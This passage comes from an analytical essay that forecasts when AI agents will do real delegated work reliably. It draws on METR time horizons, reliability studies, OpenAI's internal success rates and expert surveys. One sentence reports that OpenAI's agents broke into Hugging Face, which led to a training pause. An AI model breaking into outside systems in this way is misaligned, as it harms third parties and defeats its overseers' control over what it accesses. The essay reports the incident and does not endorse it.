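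- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instruction.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm it does.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The most recent included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran the models on two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning, and τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers who want refunds, changes or cancellations. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

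Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team then reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats. They asked the agent after each task how confident it was.

Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Newer models stated confidence levels closer to their actual success rates. They also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

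Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less consistent. The team suggests that larger models vary more between attempts because they can approach a task in more ways.

Is the gap between accuracy and reliability real, or does it come from the way the team measured it? Their score for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that pass. With five attempts it works like this:

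| Attempts that pass | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 36% |
| 3 of 5 | 4% |
| 0 of 5 | 100% |

An agent that improves from no passes to four has become far more useful, but its score falls from 100% to 36%. The team designed the score this way so that better accuracy would not automatically count as better reliability. As a result, rapid progress on hard tasks can hold the score down for a while. The all-three success rate is more useful for forecasting delegation because it rises only when an agent becomes both capable and consistent.

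The study has other limits, most of which the team acknowledges. It used one harness per benchmark and only 26 customer-service tasks. An earlier version reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but readers found a mistake in the stated calculation, so those figures may no longer hold. The models tested are older than the current leaders. The same formula gives about 77% for GPT-6 Astra's ShellBench results, although the tasks are different and results are more likely to match across three attempts than across five.

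The results on predictability may matter most for delegation. If Astra could recognise the quarter of ShellBench tasks that it fails every time and hand them back, it would pass 83% of attempts at the rest, without becoming any better at the tasks. That requires an agent to tell its good work from its bad. Rabanser and colleagues measured this as the chance that an agent is more confident about a success than about a failure. On τ-bench it generally improved in recent models, but on GAIA it didn't, and in some of the newest models it got worse. An owner can partly make up for this by recording which tasks the agent gets right, but only for tasks that recur.

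Inconsistency would stop being a problem if agents became accurate enough, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. In *New Paper*, their summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan agree, but they think unsupervised high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy and doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that. They reject a straight-line extrapolation of their own results, which would reach 100% reliability in three years, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

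### The cost of each further nine

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving software team, made the same argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about the same amount of work. He expected agents to be able to do the work of an employee or an intern in about a decade.

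Karpathy's precedent was self-driving cars. Around 2014 he took a test ride in one of Google's cars, and it drove perfectly. The project, by then called Waymo, didn't open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. Karpathy estimated that in his five years at Tesla the team gained two or three nines of reliability.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a car has to react at once and can't undo a collision, while an agent can stop to ask a question, and its owner can often discard bad work. Karpathy answered that serious software is closer to driving than it looks, because one mistake can expose millions of people's private data. He is right about that kind of software, but his argument doesn't apply to a first draft of a report.

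Karpathy's rule about nines is also compatible with much earlier dates than his own. On both curves fitted to Opus 4.5, each further nine of reliability takes a fixed number of doublings in the time horizon, about 3.3 if the failure rate is constant and 5.7 on METR's type of curve. If the time horizon doubles every four months, each nine takes about 13 months on the first curve and 23 on the second. Karpathy estimated that Tesla took 20 to 30 months per nine.

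| Starting from 90% on a given kind of task | Time at 13 months per nine | Time at 23 months per nine |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 99.9% | 2.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 99.999% | 4.4 years | 7.6 years |

All of these times assume that doublings continue at today's pace, and nobody has checked either curve at such high success rates. If progress returned to a doubling every seven months, the times in the last row would become roughly 8 and 13 years.

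Agents' time horizons have grown quickly in the 14 months since the interview, but there is much less evidence that agents have added nines of reliability. On ShellBench's everyday errands, the best combination of model, harness and effort level passes 67% of attempts, which is short of the first nine (90%).

A decade therefore looks too long an estimate for work where a 90% success rate is enough and someone can catch the failures, but it is still reasonable for unsupervised work that needs a 99.999% success rate.

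## Adjusting for the difference between tests and workplaces

GPT-6 Astra has a 50% time horizon of about a working week on METR's tests. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's researchers delegated their own work to agents in October 2026, the agents completed only 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Workplace automation tends to arrive later than forecasts based on test scores predict, in large part because of gaps like this one.

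The gap between test and workplace performance has several causes, and better models don't remove all of them. A newer model may catch an unstated requirement that the current one misses, but it still can't log in to a system if nobody has given it the password.

### Unstated context

A fair test has to give the agent everything it needs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: all can be scored by a computer, none involve other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Lee adds that a task at work is often connected to other tasks, that its goal can change halfway through, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

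An assistant who has worked for a manager for three years knows things a new one doesn't, such as which restaurant the manager means by "the usual place" and that the manager fell out with its owner last month. In METR's comparison of software contractors with regular maintainers, the contractors lacked this kind of knowledge and took 5 to 18 times as long. An agent usually starts a job without such knowledge, as the contractors did.

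Witkin is right that a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean a 16-hour horizon on anybody's ordinary work. But he goes too far in concluding that METR's benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because success rates on OpenAI's real tasks rose over the same months as test scores.

### Results that are costly to check

Tests favour work that is easy to grade. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which grading took a lot of effort. The researchers got the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers from their writers, then gave the questions to agents, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend on each. Those writers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

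The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults the experts later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The research team then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to understand what had gone wrong. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, judging the work required people with months of experience of each question, and few companies can spare such people to check every result.

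The cost of checking also determines how useful a given success rate is. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, the agent succeeds with probability p, and a check takes c minutes. If failed attempts are worthless and the person then has to do the task from scratch, delegating saves p × T − c minutes on average. Here is the saving on a three-hour task, using OpenAI's March and October success rates and a higher one:

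| Success rate | Saving with a 30-minute check | Saving with a 90-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (March) | 11 minutes | −49 minutes |
| 46% (October) | 53 minutes | −7 minutes |
| 80% | 114 minutes | 54 minutes |

Doubling the agent's success rate makes delegation almost five times as valuable when its work is quick to check, but delegation still wastes time in October if checking is slow. Two departments with the same agent could therefore start delegating a year or more apart.

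### Missing access and permissions

A benchmark gives the agent working tools and permission to use them. At work, one of the four colleagues may keep her calendar in a system the agent can't open, or the restaurant may require a deposit on a card the agent isn't allowed to use. Companies impose some of these limits deliberately, as OpenAI does with Presence and Anthropic does with Duet.

Such limits reduce the damage an agent can do, so a company may be right to keep them long after the agent could work without them. They also make failures hard to interpret. If an agent can't finish a report because it lacks access to the sales database, a better model won't help, but an administrator could grant access in an afternoon. Forecasters who have records of failed attempts should count failures caused by these limits separately.

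### Running cost

Running cost is hardly a reason to delay using agents for everyday errands, since GPT-6.1 Sol attempts a ShellBench task for about 19 cents. Cost is a bigger obstacle in research. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up 62% from September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but another company would have to. By comparison, a person paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

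METR used that hourly rate to work out when people cost less than agents. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

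METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The contest is also a hard case for agents, because the volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, which left few easy gains. But the pattern matters for forecasts, because an agent may do the first $1,000 of work on a project more cheaply than a person and the next $10,000 less cheaply. Agents may therefore be able to do the whole project well before it makes sense to let them.

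### Bottlenecks elsewhere in the job

If agents speed up one part of a job, the other parts limit how much faster the whole job gets. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

A simple formula shows how both figures can be true. If a share s of the work speeds up by a factor of k and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by

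1 / (1 − s + s/k)

A rise of 180% means k is 2.8. Releases then rise by 30% if coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. At that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product.

This is an illustration, since the 180% is the top of a range and nobody knows whether each piece of code was worth as much as before. Developers may have written a lot of code they didn't need. Downloads did not rise, which suggests that demand for new software is another limit. A forecaster who used coding activity to predict software releases would have been far too optimistic.

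OpenAI expects the same in its own research. The September edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that computing power also limits progress. But the bottlenecks can change. Some OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed. Attendance has fallen in 2026 as agents have taken over the troubleshooting, and one team has ended its office hours.

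### Slow adoption and forced pauses

After METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new autonomy record wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. That is an opinion, but OpenAI's figures show that adoption takes time even among the people who build the agents. In January, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. Until June, the research organisation's agents together worked fewer hours than its staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work.

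By October the figure had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. OpenAI went from modest to very heavy use in about nine months. It had its own models and enthusiastic staff, and it didn't need purchasing approval, so nine months is closer to a minimum than to a typical time.

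Safety incidents can also force a delay. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When OpenAI then restricted work on Astra, other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power in the following week. A forecast can allow for such pauses by giving later dates a little more probability.

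### How OpenAI measured its agents

OpenAI's figures deserve a closer look because they come from real work and cover several months:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks are whatever OpenAI's staff chose to give coding agents. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. In September OpenAI explained that it used an AI agent to classify these sessions. It kept only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, and grouped them by the estimated time a person would need. Its monthly chart left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

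In that edition, a task could count as a success even if a person intervened. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, and OpenAI also updated its method in other ways. The March and October rates can therefore be compared with each other but shouldn't be combined with September's.

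The method could make the success rates too high or too low. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes some of the work that is hardest to judge, which would raise the rates. But a researcher's vague or impossible request can cause a failure that no person could have avoided, which would lower them.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
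| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

These differences make the trend harder to interpret. If staff gave agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and the coding tasks in the last row, the overall rate would be 52%. If they then learned to delegate four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68% without any change in the model. OpenAI warns that the mix may have shifted as its models improved. It could equally have shifted toward harder tasks, because people tend to try those on a better agent. In that case, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement.

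Some failures are also hard to find. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

### Naam's case against time-horizon forecasts

Ramez Naam thinks these data refute the best-known forecasts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), he compares the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time in tests with the length at work. He makes separate claims about the current length and its growth.

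Naam estimates from OpenAI's data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes, a figure already adjusted upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. Similar data for one period, which Google published when it released Gemini 4 Argon, give about nine minutes. Horizons projected from test scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. He puts the original *AI 2027* scenario more than 100 times too high.

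To estimate growth, Naam uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's internal version of the index has been rising by 16.4 points a year, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months. Naam finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly than this between June and October, so the gap between tests and work is widening.

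The growth claim matters more because, as Naam acknowledges, even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. If agents improve as fast at real work as on tests, they would close a 33-fold gap in about a year and a half. If they improve much more slowly, the forecasts could be wrong by many years.

### The fast rise in the same data

The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, but a rough calculation shows that this is compatible with slow growth. The table shows the results of fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

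| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents got much better at tasks they used to fail, but the length of the tasks they can complete reliably hardly changed. Optimists can cite the first row as evidence for their view, while Naam can cite the second.

The second row is much less certain, because it projects from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, and the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes with a doubling time of only 6 months. The 50% horizon would barely move. Naam's estimate draws on more detailed data than these four percentages, but it covers only four months, and the mix of tasks may have changed during that time.

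Some of the 33-fold gap also reflects whose time is measured, because METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced staff, dividing by METR's factor of 5 to 18 would leave an unexplained gap of about two- to sevenfold. The comparison with *AI 2027* has a similar problem, because its forecast was for tasks measured on METR's scale. Naam himself points out that *AI 2027* had warned that real work might lag well behind.

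Naam's data are good evidence that METR's hours shouldn't be read as hours of real work. They also bear more directly than any benchmark on what a person can safely delegate. But they don't show that the trend on METR's own tasks is wrong, and the series is too short to establish that AI performance on real work will keep improving slowly.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

People who expect fast progress also reply that AI already speeds up research a great deal despite its failures. Their best evidence is an investigation at Anthropic in which METR attributed most of a roughly twofold speed-up in model improvement to AI.

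METR had unusually good access. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who quotes the report at length, this included scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models affect this figure, which an earlier Anthropic document had put at 1.7 without the newest ones.

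METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements.

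Readers can't settle these doubts themselves because of Anthropic's redactions. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback partly because the details were commercially sensitive, according to his statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Even if METR's estimate is exactly right, it doesn't contradict Naam's figures for unaided work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant. A researcher who runs four agents at once, rejects the bad results and corrects the others can work much faster even if each agent fails half the time. McCandlish reads METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

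The investigation is therefore evidence about how quickly the next models will arrive, which a forecaster can use when choosing a doubling time, but it is weak evidence about when people can stop supervising them. It also measures progress by benchmark scores, which Naam objects to, so it can't show that performance on real work is improving as fast as the scores.

### What workers expect and what the clock shows

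Forecasters can't correct a forecast simply by asking people how much agents help them. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff with access to its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

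METR's own 2025 trial had given it good reason to be cautious about such impressions. In the trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

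The trial covered only 16 people, using early-2025 tools on projects where they had more context than any AI, so it is weak evidence of how much today's agents help. Its more lasting result is that people who had just done the work were wrong about whether the tools had helped or hindered them.

When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, some developers held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. If the tasks that benefit most from AI never enter the trial, its result will understate how much AI helps. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measures how much they get done.

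METR believes AI now helps developers more than it did before, but it no longer trusts this design to measure how much and is reworking it. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, doubts that anyone can still run a good controlled experiment when developers refuse to work without AI. He also notes that the trials measured individuals rather than teams working on a company's products.

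Official safety assessments have the same problem. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Employees' opinions are still useful for finding out why agents fail, but forecasters need records of the work to measure how often they fail.

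### Choosing a correction

The correction should depend on the work in question, so a single rule such as "add two years" won't do. This procedure uses local evidence where it exists:

1. Decide whether the forecast is about ability, unsupervised work, adoption or output. Slow purchasing is a reason to move an adoption date but not an ability date.
2. Take about 50 recently completed tasks whose duration is known. Run an agent on them with the access it would really have, and let the people who need the results judge them. With 50 tasks, chance alone can move a 60% success rate by about 14 percentage points either way, which is accurate enough to reveal a large gap.
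3. If that isn't possible, borrow a ratio from the most similar workplace. A factor of 5 to 18 is reasonable for software work that depends on knowing the project, and about 33 for unaided AI research at 80% success.
4. Convert the gap into time by multiplying log₂ of the ratio by a doubling time. Use at least two doubling times, since progress at work may be slower than in tests.
5. For an adoption forecast, add the time needed for access, budgets and training. The company's last comparable software purchase is a better guide than a national average.
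6. For a forecast of output, estimate what share of the job the agent speeds up, and use the formula for bottlenecks.

Forecasters can easily count the same delay twice. A ratio measured at 80% success compares one 80% horizon with another, so a forecaster starting from a 50% horizon must convert it to an 80% horizon before applying the ratio. If the test run in step 2 used the agent's real permissions, its failures already include those caused by missing access.

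Suppose a laboratory like OpenAI's wants to know when agents will complete four-hour tasks unaided 80% of the time. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in early 2026. For real work, the starting point is Naam's figure of 16 minutes in October 2026, and reaching four hours from there takes 3.9 doublings.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's November update | December 2027 |
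| 5 months | 50% horizon in OpenAI's data | Mid-2028 |
| 19 months | 80% horizon in OpenAI's data | Late 2032 |

The delay is nearly two years in the first row and more than six in the last. Mid-2028 is a sensible central date, because the 5-month figure comes from real work and doesn't depend on small differences in the data. The 19-month figure is too sensitive to such differences to be the main estimate, but it describes the dependable work that the laboratory is asking about, so the forecast should include a real chance of a date in the 2030s.

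Repeating step 2 every few months, with new tasks of the same kind, will show whether the correction needs to change. It is probably too large if:

- Success on the company's own tasks rises faster than the forecast assumed.
- Staff give agents harder work and the success rate holds steady.
- People intervene less often, and later checks don't turn up more mistakes.

It is probably too small if:

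- Benchmark scores keep rising while the share of results that people accept unchanged does not.
- Staff spend more time checking and repairing agents' work than the forecast allowed for.
- Activity grows much faster than finished output, as it did for the developers whom Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied.
- Each new model fails on the same tasks for the same reason, such as a database that it can't open.

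Higher spending on agents is weak evidence about whether they are improving, because it could mean either that they have become more useful or that they need more attempts to produce one good result.

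## Combining trends and expert opinion into a dated forecast

The calculation for a laboratory like OpenAI's gave dates from December 2027 to late 2032, depending on the doubling time. Because that range is wide, it helps to compare it with other forecasts. Those run from 2027 to 2050 and beyond, but many of the forecasters are answering different questions.

### Forecasts that are still open

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and members of the public between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked them when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

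The institute also asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and set a very high bar for it. A commercial system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Including the 20% chance that this doesn't happen would move the experts' median to roughly 2057.

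Another open forecast is for the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's spring median as mid-2028, and in August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, gives a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The August dates assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a calendar forecast has to add time for pauses like OpenAI's.

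AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January. According to the AI Futures Project, which helped write it, the survey covers benchmark scores, company revenues, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. One question is what the doubling time of METR's time horizon will be at the end of the year. In March, traders on a Manifold betting market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, gave a 53% chance to a figure under four months and 5% to one over seven. METR's November figure of 3.6 months is in the range they thought likely. The answer could still be disputed, because results on a new set of tasks count only if the tasks are a "clear successor" of comparable difficulty.

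FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) provides the most useful comparison for Metaculus. It plots the site's forecast alongside those of well-known researchers, company heads and FutureSearch itself, on a chart that runs from 2026 to 2046. The title refers to *all* cognitive labour but the caption refers to *most* of it, and automating the last few percent could take years.

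### Definitions and beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute's results make it possible to roughly separate the effect of the question from the effect of the forecaster's beliefs. The same experts' median dates for eight-hour software tasks and for AGI are 20 years apart, while experts and superforecasters answering the same question have medians two years apart. So among people who follow AI closely, the choice of question matters far more than the choice of forecaster. The public's median is another seven years later, and that difference must come from beliefs.

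These beliefs are mostly about what happens after 2026. The institute also asked each group to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of this year, up from 1.5 hours in April. The table shows when each group would expect a model to reach eight hours if the pace in its short-term forecast continued.

| Group | Median forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours at the same pace | Median date the group gave |
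|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

The three groups give similar forecasts for 2026. After that, the superforecasters roughly continue the trend, while the experts and the public either expect it to slow sharply or did not notice what their first answer implied.

Progress has already exceeded the short-term forecasts. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. By November, the reported 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours. If Astra's 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, which is METR's average ratio, then its 80% horizon is about eight hours, and the event that experts expected in 2030 happened in September 2026. The ratio varies between models, so Astra's 80% horizon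 could be between about 4 and 13 hours.

The automated coder shows how disagreement can arise even among people who use the same definition and the same method. The simplest version of the AI Futures Project's model uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

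date = today + log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)) × doubling time

Kokotajlo's medians are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The first row below uses those numbers from August 2026, and each later row changes one of them to another value from the update.

| Assumption | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | May 2029 |
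| Uplift now is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An uplift of 32 is needed | September 2028 |

The largest difference, 20 months, comes from different estimates of today's uplift. METR thinks its range is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part, and the staff survey is probably too high. Measuring today's uplift better would resolve more of the dispute than further argument about the future.

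### How much weight a source deserves

A forecaster's record counts most when the earlier questions resemble the new one. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in the 2025 AI Digest survey was close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. That is a reason to trust the same people's forecasts of benchmark scores next year, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts of how many firms will use agents. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a good one-year record doesn't show whose view of the 2030s is right.

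Working closely with the data doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. A trader quoted in Manifold's *Best METR time horizons in 2026* polled about a dozen METR staff, who on average gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of the year and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. The reported figure is now about 40 hours. That doesn't refute a 29% forecast, but the people who run the test evidently didn't expect it.

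Incentives are a reason to discount a source, though not to ignore it. An executive raising money gains from an early date, and a forecaster known for predicting one loses face by changing it. Even honest people can choose inputs that produce the date they already wanted. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges this risk. Its forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their parameters, though Lifland had seen the simple model's output before he set his. It is better to write down every input first and run the calculation once.

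Forecasting methods can also share inputs, which is easier to miss. Kokotajlo extrapolated from uplift, revenue and time horizons, got nearly the same date from all three, and became somewhat more confident. But he chose the parameters for all three, and all three use the same model of how AI capability grows. He had also lengthened his doubling time for uplift partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. The agreement is some evidence for the date, since the three calculations could have given dates years apart, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters.

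A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly this matters. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, then n forecasters are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth just under 2. The 421 people in the 2025 survey came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. Adding more readers of the same newsletter would hardly improve the average. One forecaster with records of real delegated work might.

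### Averaging probabilities or dates

Suppose Ana gives a 60% chance that an event happens by the end of 2028, with a median in mid-2028, and Ben gives it 5%, with a median in 2036. Averaging their medians gives 2032, a date that neither thinks especially likely, and hides that Ana expects the event very soon. Averaging their probabilities gives a 33% chance by the end of 2028, which a company planning for that year can use.

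Averaging probabilities is usually better, because it keeps the early and late possibilities and still works if a forecaster thinks the event may never happen. The AI Futures Project does this by combining its three methods in a weighted mixture. AI Digest instead takes the median of the forecasters' medians, which leaves out how unsure each forecaster was.

Neither kind of average can correct for forecasts that define the event differently. Averaging the experts' forecast of 2030 for eight-hour tasks with their forecast of 2050 for AGI would give 2040, which is not a forecast for either milestone.

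### A worked forecast for freelance projects

When will agents be able to do most freelance projects well enough for a paying client? The Remote Labor Index is the closest measure, and a checkable version of the question could read like this:

> By the given date, the Center for AI Safety or Scale Labs will have published an automation rate of at least 90% for a single agent on the Remote Labor Index. People must have judged the work on at least 200 of the current 240 projects, and the agent must have cost no more, on average, than the professionals charged.

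If the two organisations stop testing first, the answer is no.

*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) dates the first result, 2.5%, to October 2025 and the latest to July 2026. The calculations below use 15.8% for July. Using the 16.1% first reported would make the forecast dates only about a week earlier.

The simplest extrapolation assumes a constant doubling time. The rate doubled 2.7 times in eight months, or once every three months. Going from 15.8% to 90% takes another 2.5 doublings, so agents would reach 90% after seven and a half months, in February 2027. The same curve would pass 100% by the end of March, so the doubling has to slow at some point. It will probably slow well before 90%, since the remaining projects are increasingly the difficult ones.

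Log-odds avoid that problem. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p / (1 − p). A success rate of 2.5% means odds of 1 to 39, 15.8% means about 1 to 5.3, and 90% means 9 to 1. Odds can rise without limit while the percentage stays below 100. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so if the odds double at regular intervals, the log-odds rise in a straight line. The percentage then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

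The odds of success on the Remote Labor Index rose 7.3-fold in eight months, doubling every 2.8 months. To reach 9 to 1, a 90% success rate, they have to rise another 48-fold, or 5.6 doublings. At the same pace, that would take about 15 and a half months, until October 2027.

| Date | Constant doubling | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | 6.3% | 6.5% |
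| July 2026 | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| December 2026 | 50% | 39% |
| March 2027 | 100% | 58% |
| July 2027 | Impossible | 79% |

Both curves pass exactly through the two results used to fit them, as they would for any two results, because each has two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a rate of growth. A third result could help choose between them only if it came from a period in which they differ clearly. The best rate in February 2026 was 4.2%, below both curves, which were then only 0.2 percentage points apart. That result is slight evidence against both curves but doesn't help choose between them.

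The July score is the latest available, but Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on the grading rubrics. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch's tasks differ from the freelance ones, and a partial score on a rubric isn't an acceptance rate. Still, it would be surprising if agents that fell short at Epoch in November could satisfy nine in ten freelance clients by February, so the log-odds date is the better place to start.

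### Widening the range

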